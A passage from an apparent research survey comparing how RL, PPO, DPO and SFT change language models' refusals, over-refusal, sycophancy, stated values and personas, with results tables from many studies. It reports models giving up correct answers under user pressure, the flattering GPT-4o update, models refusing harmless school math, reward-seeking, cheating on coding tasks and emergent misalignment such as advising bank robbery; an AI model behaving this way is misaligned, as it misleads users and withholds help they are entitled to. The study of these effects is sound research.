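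$$\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}, \qquad w = e^{g/\beta}$$

where the covariance and the average are over the starting model's answers. This has the same form as the Price equation for traits that spread without being rewarded. If correctness and safety are independent, safety doesn't change. On prompts where every answer earns zero reward, the ideal policy doesn't change at all. A real network uses the same weights for mathematics and for harmful requests, however, so training on one can still affect the other.

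On five sets of unsafe requests, the share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 points across six RL models and rose by about 25 points across two SFT models. But the whole decrease came from two RL runs that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that gave harmful answers to about 60 percent of the requests before RL. In the other four RL runs, the share rose by 0.6 to 4 points.

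Both SFT models started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, as did one of the RL models. Pooling the five sets of requests gives these rates:

| Model | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.8% |
| After RL on mathematics | 13.8% |
| OpenThinker-32B (SFT) | 25.0% |
| s1.1-32B (SFT) | 44.1% |

RL did the least damage here, but Cho and colleagues used SFT models that other groups had trained on different data. The two SFT models differ by 19 points, more than the 11 points between the RL model and OpenThinker, so the data could account for much of the difference between RL and SFT.

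Offline preference training can also weaken refusals. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports DPO runs on Chatbot Arena votes, which reflect general preferences. Refusals of harmful requests fell by 9.1 points in a model whose pretraining ended on web text and by 6.8 points in one whose pretraining ended on safety data. The results varied little across three seeds. On the unsafe prompts in XSTest, refusals fell by 15.5 and 11.7 points, respectively.

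These runs had no PPO counterpart, but Ivison and colleagues trained models with both PPO and DPO on Chatbot Arena data, and nearly all of PPO's safety advantage came from that dataset. PPO may therefore preserve more of a model's refusals than DPO does when general preference data discourages them. The two studies used different models and tests, so this is only a plausible reading.

### When safety is the goal

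RL also compares well with SFT when developers train for safety itself. In *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025), the researchers trained reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The RL run used the prompts of a safety dataset called STAR-1 and a separate reward model. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1, with higher scores better on every test:

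| Training | AttaQ (safety) | AIR-Bench (refusals) | AIME24 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 46.3 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 42.6 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 46.9 |
| Contrastive training on R2D-R1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 41.7 |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.5 |

RL did best, but on AttaQ it beat SFT on the same prompts by only 0.02, while scores from training on the two SFT datasets differed by 0.39. The contrastive run used different prompts, so its lower scores can't be attributed to offline training alone. The reward model also gave the RL run information that the SFT data lacked. Because AIR-Bench rewards refusal, its scores could hide an increase in over-refusal.

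SFT for safety doesn't have to damage reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) revised safety data to be closer to what the model would write itself. Models trained with SFT on the revised data kept more reasoning ability than those trained on the original data, and were about as safe or safer.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured over-refusal for both SFT and PPO in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They started from a version of Llama 3 8B without safeguards and trained it to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The harmless examples were either general instructions or 248 harmful requests rewritten to remove the harmful part. For instance, a request to steal documents from a locked filing cabinet became a request to retrieve them legally.

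| Training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless look-alikes refused | Ordinary chat refused | School math refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 16.8% | 5.0% | 0% |
| SFT, general examples | 1.4% | 99.9% | 57.2% | 95.8% |
| PPO, general examples | 8.2% | 98.5% | 6.7% | 0% |
| SFT, matched examples | 8.0% | 59.2% | 21.1% | 1.0% |
| PPO, matched examples | 25.3% | 57.1% | 4.4% | 0% |

With general examples, the SFT model refused nearly every school math problem and the PPO model refused none. Both refused almost all the harmless look-alikes.

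Two of the runs answered about 8 percent of harmful requests, so they can be compared at equal safety. SFT with matched harmless examples refused look-alikes at a rate 39 percentage points lower than PPO with general examples, but its refusal rate on ordinary chat was 14 points higher. PPO thus kept refusals from spreading to ordinary requests, while the choice of harmless examples mattered more for the look-alikes. All these rates come from keyword searches, which can miscount evasive or meaningless answers.

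RL can also cause over-refusal. Kim and colleagues gave full reward to any answer to a harmful prompt that a moderation program rated below 0.1 for harm, so even a short apology or a blank answer could earn it. When they ran GRPO on harmful prompts alone, the reward quickly reached its maximum, answers became very short, and the model refused harmless requests too. Adding harmless prompts, with a separate reward for helpfulness, prevented this.

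One experiment compared SFT, DPO and GRPO from the same 1.5-billion-parameter checkpoint, using the same prompts and amount of computation. GRPO with written reasoning gave the best balance between resisting attacks and answering the safe XSTest prompts. A larger share of harmful prompts made the GRPO models safer and more likely to refuse, but it had little effect on the safety of the SFT and DPO models. The SFT answers came from DeepSeek R1, and the DPO loss included an SFT term, so sampling wasn't the only difference between the methods.

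The ranking also depended on the attack. SFT with reasoning was more resistant than GRPO without reasoning to GCG, which uses the model's weights to optimize a string of characters. GRPO without reasoning was more resistant to PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request.

*Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024) reports results for DPO and RL after the same kind of SFT on Llama 3 8B. After SFT, 90.5 percent of answers to harmful requests were not unsafe, and the model avoided over-refusal 90.5 percent of the time. DPO changed these figures to 95.2 and 86.6 percent, and RL changed them to 92.4 and 91.0 percent. DPO improved safety more but increased over-refusal, while RL slightly improved both measures. The average of the two measures differs by less than a point between DPO and RL, which is too little to establish an advantage for RL without repeated runs.

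DPO can also reduce over-refusal. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model trained with SFT to refuse harmful requests in Hausa also refused 40.5 percent of harmless ones. Adding DPO cut this to 11.0 percent, and the model still refused every harmful request. Before DPO, this model had far more false refusals than the Llama model, which may explain why DPO reduced its false refusals but increased the Llama model's.

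## Measuring changes in sycophancy

Researchers often attribute sycophancy to preference training, reasoning that people prefer answers that agree with them. But PPO and DPO learn from the same annotator choices, so this preference alone can't explain why one method would produce a more sycophantic model than the other. The difference could come from the algorithm, the answers in the preference data, or an earlier training stage.

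### How optimization amplifies agreement

Preference training can turn a slight bias toward agreement into a strong one. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze prompts in which the user states or implies something false. They divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct them.

The best policy under the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescales. Let $p$ be the share of the reference model's answers that agree, and suppose that every agreeing answer scores $\delta$ points higher than every correcting one. The share after training is

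$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\delta/\beta}}{p\,e^{\delta/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

If the reference model agrees 30 percent of the time, the reward advantage is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.5, agreement rises to about 54 percent. With $\beta = 0.1$ it rises to 98 percent. A model that agreed only 1 percent of the time would reach just 2.7 percent at $\beta = 0.5$, so a model that rarely gives in to begin with is fairly safe from weak optimization. (Shapira and colleagues use $\beta$ for the inverse of this coefficient, so a larger $\beta$ in their paper means stronger optimization.)

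Real scores vary among both agreeing and correcting answers, so agreement rises exactly when the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ is higher for the agreeing ones. This is a covariance condition like the one in the Price equation for traits that spread without being rewarded.

The exponential gives extra weight to the highest scores. Suppose all correcting answers score 0, 90 percent of agreeing answers score −0.2, and the other 10 percent score 1. Agreeing answers score slightly lower on average, and training with $\beta = 2$ lowers agreement from 30 to 29.6 percent. Training with $\beta = 0.5$ raises it to 37 percent, because the few high-scoring answers get much more weight. Two runs that differ only in how strongly they optimize, as set by $\beta$, can therefore move sycophancy in opposite directions.

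The reward advantage comes from the annotators. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an advantage of 0.5 means that they choose an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects the user 62 percent of the time. They may find agreement more supportive or share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers.

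One study measured how often public reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. A model wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question, and the reward models scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions.

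The study then used a reward model to pick the best of several answers from an SFT model. As the number of answers grew, the picks became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward was higher for agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. Picking answers doesn't change the model's weights, so a biased reward model can amplify sycophancy without further training of the SFT model. A PPO model was also more sycophantic than the SFT model it was trained from, but the study had no DPO model to compare it with.

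The formula describes the optimum that PPO and DPO share, so in theory they amplify agreement equally. The choice of algorithm affects sycophancy only where training departs from that optimum. For example, a reward model might generalize a preference for agreement to new wordings better than DPO's implicit reward does.

The two methods also differ in how easily developers can correct the bias. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest change that prevents amplification is a penalty on agreeing with false claims. In the 54 percent example, the penalty is 0.5, which cancels the reward advantage. In an online run, developers can subtract it from the score of each new answer that agrees with a false claim, if a program can detect such answers. With DPO, they would have to relabel the pairs or change the loss.

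### Sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs

DPO can raise sycophancy even when the preference pairs don't favor agreement. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found this in OLMo 3 7B. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all 49 models in the study answered correctly. After each answer, the user objected with one of 11 messages, such as "Are you sure?", and the researchers counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

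In about half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, the chosen answer comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. For most of the others, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse answers from a pool of 23 models. Blank and colleagues trained new models on parts of this dataset using different losses.

| Training from the OLMo 3 SFT model | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
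| DPO on all pairs (official checkpoint) | 31.6% |
| DPO on the Qwen pairs | 38.1% |
| DPO on the Qwen pairs, labels reversed | 0.6% |
| DPO on the GPT-judged pairs | 21.1% |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 21.3% |
| Six other contrastive losses | 32.4–44.5% |

SFT on the chosen answers increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, while every contrastive loss, including IPO and SimPO, increased it at least as much as DPO. The contrast between chosen and rejected answers therefore seems to matter more than the particular loss. The highest figure, 44.5 percent, is unreliable because the model that produced it repeated its correct first answer to only 55 percent of the questions, but another loss reached 44.1 percent without this problem.

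Reversing the labels nearly eliminated switching, but it also taught the model to write like Qwen3-0.6B, and accuracy on the full question set fell from 56 to 39 percent. Many of the lost points came from answers so wordy that they reached the length limit.

Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs contain a user correcting a fact, and the chosen answer doesn't give in to a mistaken user in any of them. An AI judge found agreement with the user's view in 5.9 percent of chosen answers and 6.4 percent of rejected ones. When only one of the two answers endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one 10.6 percent of the time. The content of the pairs favors correcting the user, so training can't have caused the increase by amplifying a visible preference for agreement.

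Blank and colleagues trace it to the models that wrote the pairs. If model $C$ writes every chosen answer and model $R$ every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}$$

This reward is high for anything that $C$ does much more often than $R$, even if $C$ seldom does it. Qwen3-32B abandoned 13.6 percent of its correct answers and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6 percent, a ratio of about 23. This could explain why the trained model abandoned 38.1 percent, nearly three times the rate of Qwen3-32B, whose answers it learned to prefer. Imitation alone would have brought it to about 13.6 percent.

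However, the formula covers only answers to the training prompts, where users rarely object. It predicts more switching under pressure only if a network that learns Qwen3-32B's general manner also learns how that model behaves in situations the data don't contain. To test this, the researchers trained 15 DPO models on answers from different pairs of writers. The log ratio of the writers' sycophancy rates explained 76 percent of the variance in the trained models' rates.

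Some of that relationship may reflect the writers' ability, since stronger models in the study were often more sycophantic. Qwen3-14B is stronger than Qwen3-4B but gives in slightly less often (5.3 against 6.7 percent). Even so, preferring the 14B model's answers raised OLMo 3's rate to 24.5 percent, while preferring the 4B model's answers lowered it to 6.6 percent. With two OLMo 2 models, the trained model's rate was higher when the labels favored the smaller, more sycophantic model (17.9 percent) than when they favored the larger one (11.9 percent). The difference between the Qwen3 and OLMo 2 results could also be partly noise, because the published error margins don't include variation between training runs.

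Developers can't easily filter the effect out, apparently because each pair contributes only a little. Removing the 60,000 pairs that looked most responsible based on the network's internal activity didn't reduce sycophancy. Training on 10,000 random Qwen pairs raised the rate only to 14.3 percent, while training on 75,000 raised it to 31.1 percent.

Experiments with Tülu 3 8B, another open model, show that DPO can raise or lower sycophancy from the same checkpoint. Tülu 3's official DPO stage, which used answers from a broad pool of models, lowered the rate from 11.4 to 7.0 percent. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from the two Qwen models, DPO raised the rate to 27.0 percent. Their run also used OLMo 3's training settings, but the similar increase in OLMo 3 suggests that the answers were the main cause.

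Blank and colleagues used answers that other models had written in advance for all their contrastive runs. They did not run PPO, GRPO or online DPO on these pairs. In an online run, the policy writes both answers, so the answers don't differ in who wrote them. But a reward model trained on the original pairs might learn to favor whatever distinguishes Qwen3-32B's answers from Qwen3-0.6B's, and the policy could then learn the same preference.

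OLMo 3 has an online stage after DPO, in which it learns from checkable rewards. The rate of switching barely changed during that stage, from 31.6 to 33.0 percent. This result can't be used to compare online and offline preference optimization, because the rewards didn't come from the preference pairs.

### Sycophancy before preference training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) seem to reach a different conclusion in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They tested the released checkpoints of OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and a smaller model, SmolLM3, on three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer in mathematics or medicine when the user argues against it. A benchmark by Perez and colleagues measures agreement with the user's opinions on politics, philosophy and AI research. ELEPHANT covers personal advice, where a sycophantic model might comfort users who are in the wrong or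 accept a doubtful premise.

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The SFT models already scored at least 92 percent as high as they did after preference training. The 92 percent comes from Tülu 3, whose opinion score rose from 84.8 to 92.0. This percentage is a little misleading for opinions, because a model that sided with the user at random would score 50. If only the points above 50 are counted, Tülu 3's SFT model had 83 percent of the later sycophancy.

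SFT often increased sycophancy much more than preference training did. On personal advice, OLMo 3's score rose from 52.9 to 83.9 during SFT and then to 87.9 during DPO. But models that had already gone through preference training wrote much of the SFT data. SFT may therefore have passed on sycophancy that those models learned from preference training, and Yang and colleagues couldn't trace it back that far.

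The two studies tested the same OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 checkpoints, so their results can go in one table.

| Test | OLMo 3 after SFT | OLMo 3 after DPO | Tülu 3 after SFT | Tülu 3 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User objects without naming another answer (Blank and colleagues) | 12.5 | 31.6 | 11.4 | 7.0 |
| User names a wrong answer (Blank and colleagues) | 97.5 | 96.7 | 71.4 | 61.2 |
| User argues against a correct answer (SycEval) | 60.5 | 63.8 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
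| User states an opinion (Perez) | 79.6 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| User seeks personal advice (ELEPHANT) | 83.9 | 87.9 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

The studies all found that DPO made Tülu 3 hold on to correct facts more often. For OLMo 3, SycEval and the first test both show an increase, but it is 3 points in one and 19 in the other.

The kind of pressure probably explains most of this gap. When the user named a specific wrong answer, OLMo 3's SFT model already gave in 97.5 percent of the time, which left almost no room for an increase. SycEval also uses strong pressure, with four rebuttals that escalate from a simple objection to an argument with citations. DPO made OLMo 3 also give in when the user only expressed doubt.

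SycEval's score of 60.5 left room for a larger rise, so a ceiling effect can't be the full explanation. Its questions also require free-form answers on harder material, while Blank and colleagues asked for a single letter on questions every model could answer. Developers comparing two training methods should test with both mild and strong pressure, because a test that the starting model nearly always fails can't show whether either method made the model more sycophantic.

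Sycophancy can also rise after preference training. OLMo 3's opinion score increased by 2.2 points during DPO and by 11.7 during the online stage with checkable rewards. The same kind of stage added 1.5 points in Tülu 3. The released checkpoints aren't enough to determine whether online sampling caused OLMo 3's larger rise.

### What annotators reward

If annotators rarely favored inappropriate agreement, the amplification formula would predict little increase in sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often annotators favored such agreement in three datasets of human choices. An AI grader placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and judged whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more or less agreeable than the other one.

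| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is harmless. For valid factual claims, where a good answer should agree, the difference was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. But annotators sometimes also rewarded agreement with invalid claims. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The preference therefore depends on who the annotators are and what they judge.

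Optimization can greatly amplify a weak preference. In HH-RLHF, excluding ties, annotators preferred the more agreeable answer 59 percent of the time. If the same rate held for false claims and only agreement mattered, a Bradley-Terry model would give agreeing answers a reward advantage of about 0.35. Optimizing for this reward would raise agreement from 30 to 47 percent at $\beta = 0.5$, and to 94 percent at $\beta = 0.1$. Real reward models also favor accurate answers, which reduces the effect, so these figures illustrate the amplification but don't predict its size.

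### One algorithm with different rewards

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also kept the algorithm fixed and changed the reward. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on prompts from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and an AI judge scored the answers using a written rubric. Each rubric either emphasized or suppressed a value such as supportiveness or social harmony. None mentioned sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is wrong.

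After 1,000 steps, models trained with emphasized values agreed inappropriately 39.88 percent of the time on average, compared with 36.93 percent for models trained with suppressed values and 37.89 percent for those trained with a neutral judge. The 2.95-point gap between emphasized and suppressed values is small, but it grew steadily from 0.34 points at step 10. Inappropriate agreement was also higher with emphasis than with suppression for all 20 values, which would be unlikely if the gap came from random differences between runs.

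The researchers picked these values because they expected them to make a judge favor sycophantic answers. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that a reward can change sycophancy under GRPO, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary rubrics do so. It also has no offline run for comparison.

GRPO can reduce sycophancy when the reward is designed to do so. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) first recorded a model's answers without pressure from the user. They then rewarded the model for keeping its answer when the user claimed authority, and for changing it when the evidence in the prompt changed. Sycophancy fell in all five models they trained, by up to 17 points on a test with kinds of pressure not used in training. Part of the improvement may come from the SFT before GRPO, which used the answers given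 without pressure.

Reinforcement learning from human preferences has increased some forms of sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tracked a 52-billion-parameter model as RL raised its score from a preference model. The model increasingly adapted its feedback and factual answers to the user's views, but it showed no clear trend in how often it repeated users' mistakes.

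A change of reward also contributed to the best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its updates with SFT and then online RL with several reward signals. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

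OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model thus became more sycophantic while still being trained with online RL. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and in OpenAI's early assessment, each change may have contributed. The company's usual tests didn't catch the problem because none measured sycophancy, and users in a small trial had liked the new model.

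DPO-style training can also reduce sycophancy. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write ten answers to each request for personal advice. A frozen copy of the model then played the people the user's actions would affect, such as a partner or colleague, and each could veto an answer. Answers that received no veto became the chosen answers in training. The researchers also tested the models on messages in which users said they planned to do something harmful. Of the answers that took a clear position, 52 percent of the original model's endorsed the plan, compared with 3 percent of the trained model's.

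In a tuning experiment on general advice, the choice of loss affected how often the model endorsed the user's action. After plain DPO, it did so 80 percent of the time. With an added SFT term on the chosen answer, the rate was 57 percent, close to the human rate of 53 percent. The training data also differed somewhat, because each model generated its own answers in later rounds. A larger weight on the SFT term lowered endorsement further but made the model more likely to answer as if it were a character in the user's story.

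This training was semi-online because the model wrote new answers in each of three rounds. On general advice, endorsement fell from 83 percent after the first round to 70 after the second and 45 after the third. The researchers didn't test whether more training on the first batch would have had the same effect. They found that the pairs written for Qwen3-8B also made Qwen3-32B less sycophantic, so a model can benefit from such pairs even if it didn't write them.

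### The missing comparison

None of these studies trains one model online and offline on the same preference pairs and then measures sycophancy. Blank and colleagues vary the loss and the source of the answers but never sample from the policy, and the GRPO experiments have no offline counterpart. The five-run design would provide this comparison, and OLMo 3's Qwen pairs are a good place to start because their effect under DPO is large.

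If resampled DPO and PPO also raised the rate of abandoned answers from 12 to 30 percent or more, the reward model trained on those pairs would be passing on the difference between the two writers, and switching to online training would not prevent the increase. If the rate stayed near 12 percent when the starting model wrote the answers, even in a single batch, the increase under ordinary DPO would depend on training with the writers' own text.

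The tests should include users who correct a real mistake. Otherwise, a model that never changed its answer would look like the best result.

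## Measuring changes in stated values and persona

Training can also change the opinions a model states and the character it presents. For example, a model's stated values change if it used to describe both sides of the immigration debate and now argues for one, and its persona changes if it used to be polite and now gives malicious advice. For stated values, researchers have compared PPO and DPO models trained on the same preference pairs, which has not been done for sycophancy. The models stated very different opinions, but so many settings differed that online sampling may not be the reason.

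### Three methods on the same opposed answers

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured models' stances on 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. It used 50 questions per topic, adapted from prompts written by people in 75 countries. The model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The average of these probabilities is the model's stated value on a topic, for example 0.30 support, 0.65 neutral and 0.05 oppose. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92 percent.

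To give the training methods a clear signal, the researchers had Qwen2.5-72B write one answer supporting a position and one opposing it for each of 9,453 prompts from public preference datasets. They labeled the supporting answer as chosen in half of the runs and the opposing answer as chosen in the other half. The table shows how much the probability of the preferred stance changed in a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The last two columns average the published figures over all 11 topics.

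| Training | Immigration, support preferred | Immigration, opposition preferred | All topics, support preferred | All topics, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.42 | +0.49 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.17 | +0.01 |

DPO changed the model's opinions much more than PPO, which barely changed them. The methods ranked in the same order for Qwen3 4B when training favored support for immigration, with shifts of +0.56 under DPO, +0.07 under SimPO and −0.04 under PPO.

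Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its KL penalty. They also conclude that DPO strengthens a stance the SFT model already leans toward but moves the model only partway toward one it rarely takes. Qwen's average shifts of 0.44 toward support and 0.23 toward opposition fit that description, but Llama's don't, because DPO moved Llama slightly further toward opposition than toward support, even though it had rarely expressed opposition before.

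### Other reasons for PPO's stability

DPO's learning rate was 20 times as high as that of PPO and SimPO. The researchers say they took their DPO settings from earlier work, including that of Ivison and colleagues, but in Ivison and colleagues' runs PPO had the higher learning rate. SimPO is offline like DPO but shared PPO's low learning rate. In every column of the table, SimPO's shift is closer to PPO's than to DPO's, and when opposition was preferred, SimPO changed the model even less than PPO did. The learning rate therefore explains the ranking at least as well as the difference between online and offline training does.

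Bhatia and colleagues' other explanation for SimPO is that training largely stops once the chosen answer leads by the margin $\gamma$. But SimPO's loss gives each pair a weight of $\sigma(\gamma - d)$, where $d$ is the chosen answer's current lead. With their setting of $\gamma = 0.5$, the weight at a lead of zero is 0.62, compared with 0.50 for DPO. The margin therefore makes training on a pair last longer, and DPO's weight also shrinks as the lead grows. Changing $\gamma$ had little effect in their tests, which again makes the learning rate a likelier cause.

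PPO changed the model's values more when the researchers weakened the KL penalty, so some of the stability in the table comes from the penalty strength they chose. They compared the methods after three passes over the data rather than at equal KL or equal reward, so a PPO run that failed to learn the preference would look as stable as one that learned it without side effects.

They write that a smaller $\beta$ in DPO keeps the policy closer to the reference model, whereas in the standard derivation a smaller $\beta$ lets it move further. The two could be compatible in a short run, because the gradient of the DPO loss is proportional to $\beta$ and a smaller gradient means smaller steps. However, they used the Adam optimizer, which rescales gradients and would cancel most of this effect. Developers who want DPO to preserve a model's values shouldn't lower $\beta$ based on this description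 without measuring the KL divergence.

The strongest evidence against a general rule that PPO preserves values comes from the paper's own appendix. The models in the table had gone through SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers repeated the experiment with models that had gone through SFT on Alpaca, a dataset of synthetic instructions and answers. With the same PPO settings, the results were very different:

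| Training after SFT on Alpaca | Immigration, opposition preferred | All topics, support preferred | All topics, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.37 | +0.05 | +0.36 |
| DPO | +0.26 | +0.11 | +0.27 |
| SimPO | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.02 |

When opposition was preferred, PPO moved the model further than DPO on 8 of the 11 topics, despite its much lower learning rate. (The paper prints identical shifts for Llama and Qwen here, so at least one of the two sets is probably a copying error. The result may hold for only one of the models.)

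The starting model may matter because of neutral answers. Among the WildChat examples related to the test topics, 72 percent were neutral, and most of the neutral ones sampled were refusals to take a position. Among the Alpaca examples, 67 percent were supportive. A model trained on WildChat therefore often declines to take a side. But the synthetic pairs only compare support with opposition, so the reward model doesn't learn from them whether an opinion is better than no opinion. PPO then depends on how the reward model extrapolates to the neutral answers that the policy keeps writing. After SFT on Alpaca, the policy takes sides more often, and the reward model can rank those answers reliably.

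The climate results fit this explanation. DPO lowered the WildChat model's support for climate action by 40 points, so the model must have supported it at least 40 percent of the time before DPO. Supporting answers were therefore common enough for PPO to reinforce, yet PPO raised support by only 5 points. Adding pairs that contain a neutral answer would test the explanation directly.

Much of DPO's effect was to make the model more willing to state any opinion. On abortion, the probability of a neutral answer fell by 0.86 when the preferred answers expressed support and by 0.85 when they expressed opposition. The training pairs did not directly favor opinions over neutrality, much as the single comparison in the earlier three-answer example did not favor the third answer.

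Bhatia and colleagues don't report results for several seeds, and this may be a bigger problem for PPO than for DPO. *Value Drifts* measures answers, but *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) compares weights. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B was trained to prefer helpful answers and another to prefer unhelpful ones, and the second copy's weight changes were subtracted from the first's. With DPO, this difference had almost the same direction across three seeds, with an average cosine similarity of 0.999 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). With PPO, the similarity was 0.257. Networks with different weights can still behave alike, but a single PPO run is weak evidence of what PPO usually does to a model's values.

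### Ordinary preference data and earlier training stages

Most preference datasets don't contain such opposed answers. Bhatia and colleagues found that in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the chosen and rejected answers usually take similar stances and differ mainly in style. They describe the resulting changes in values as minimal, but some are fairly large. These are the changes in the probability of support after training on UltraFeedback:

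| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate action | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

A shift of 0.27 during preference training is not negligible. SFT on Alpaca had raised Llama's support for immigration by 0.15, and SFT on WildChat had raised its neutrality on the topic by 0.38. The researchers cite both as examples of SFT strongly shaping values.

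The ranking also differs from the one on the synthetic pairs. DPO changed support least on two of the three topics, and PPO changed it substantially on climate. DPO's small changes in support partly hide a shift in both directions, since opposition to immigration and to climate action each rose by 0.10. Neutral answers became less common in all nine cases, by 5 to 24 points. Pairs that mainly reward a more helpful style may discourage answers that avoid the question, whatever opinion replaces them.

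In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found that safety-related values in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Instruct model became stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO. They could predict the changes during DPO fairly well from the preference data, without training a model (rank correlation 0.74). But according to a summary from MATS, an AI safety research program, most of the change again came from the model refusing less, and the prediction method was probably detecting this simpler tendency. Developers who see a change in stated values should therefore check whether it remains when refusals are excluded.

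*Where do LLM values come from* reports that OLMo's values changed substantially during ordinary SFT and DPO, less during SFT on reasoning, and least during RL. OLMo 3's RL stage used checkable rewards, so this ordering doesn't show that online training preserves values.

In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that SFT may determine a model's behavior as well as its opinions. The team applied Gemini's usual SFT to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, then compared them with the production models, which had also gone through RL and other later stages. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers, over-refusal, signs that the model recognized a test, and cheating on a programming task. The team also ran both kinds of model on 50,000 anonymized user prompts. Across these tests, the SFT-only and production models behaved very similarly.

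This comparison covers all the later stages together, so one stage may have undone another's effects. As with sycophancy, SFT may also have passed on traits that earlier models learned from RL. The team hadn't expected the result and warns that it may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. In o3, for example, reward-seeking grew considerably during RL.

These findings make SFT data a strong alternative explanation when two released models differ in their values. The Alpaca results also suggest repeating any comparison of PPO and DPO from more than one SFT checkpoint.

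### Harmful personas after SFT and RL

A narrow set of bad examples can cause larger changes in persona. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on coding answers with undisclosed security flaws. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

It was unclear at first whether this required SFT, in which the model learns to copy whole answers. A model prompted to give wrong answers may write them in a subtly malicious way, and SFT could pass that style on to the model being trained. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested both SFT and RL in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). In the SFT runs, GPT-4o learned from 6,000 wrong answers in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, it suggested that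 a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. In the RL runs, o3-mini wrote its own answers and an AI grader rewarded inaccurate ones.

Both kinds of training caused emergent misalignment. The grader in the RL runs returned only a score, so the model can't have copied a malicious manner from someone else's text. Wang and colleagues suggest that such training draws on a representation the model already has. In GPT-4o they found a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a toxic character. Strengthening this pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. After RL, o3-mini's written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a different persona, such as a "bad boy".

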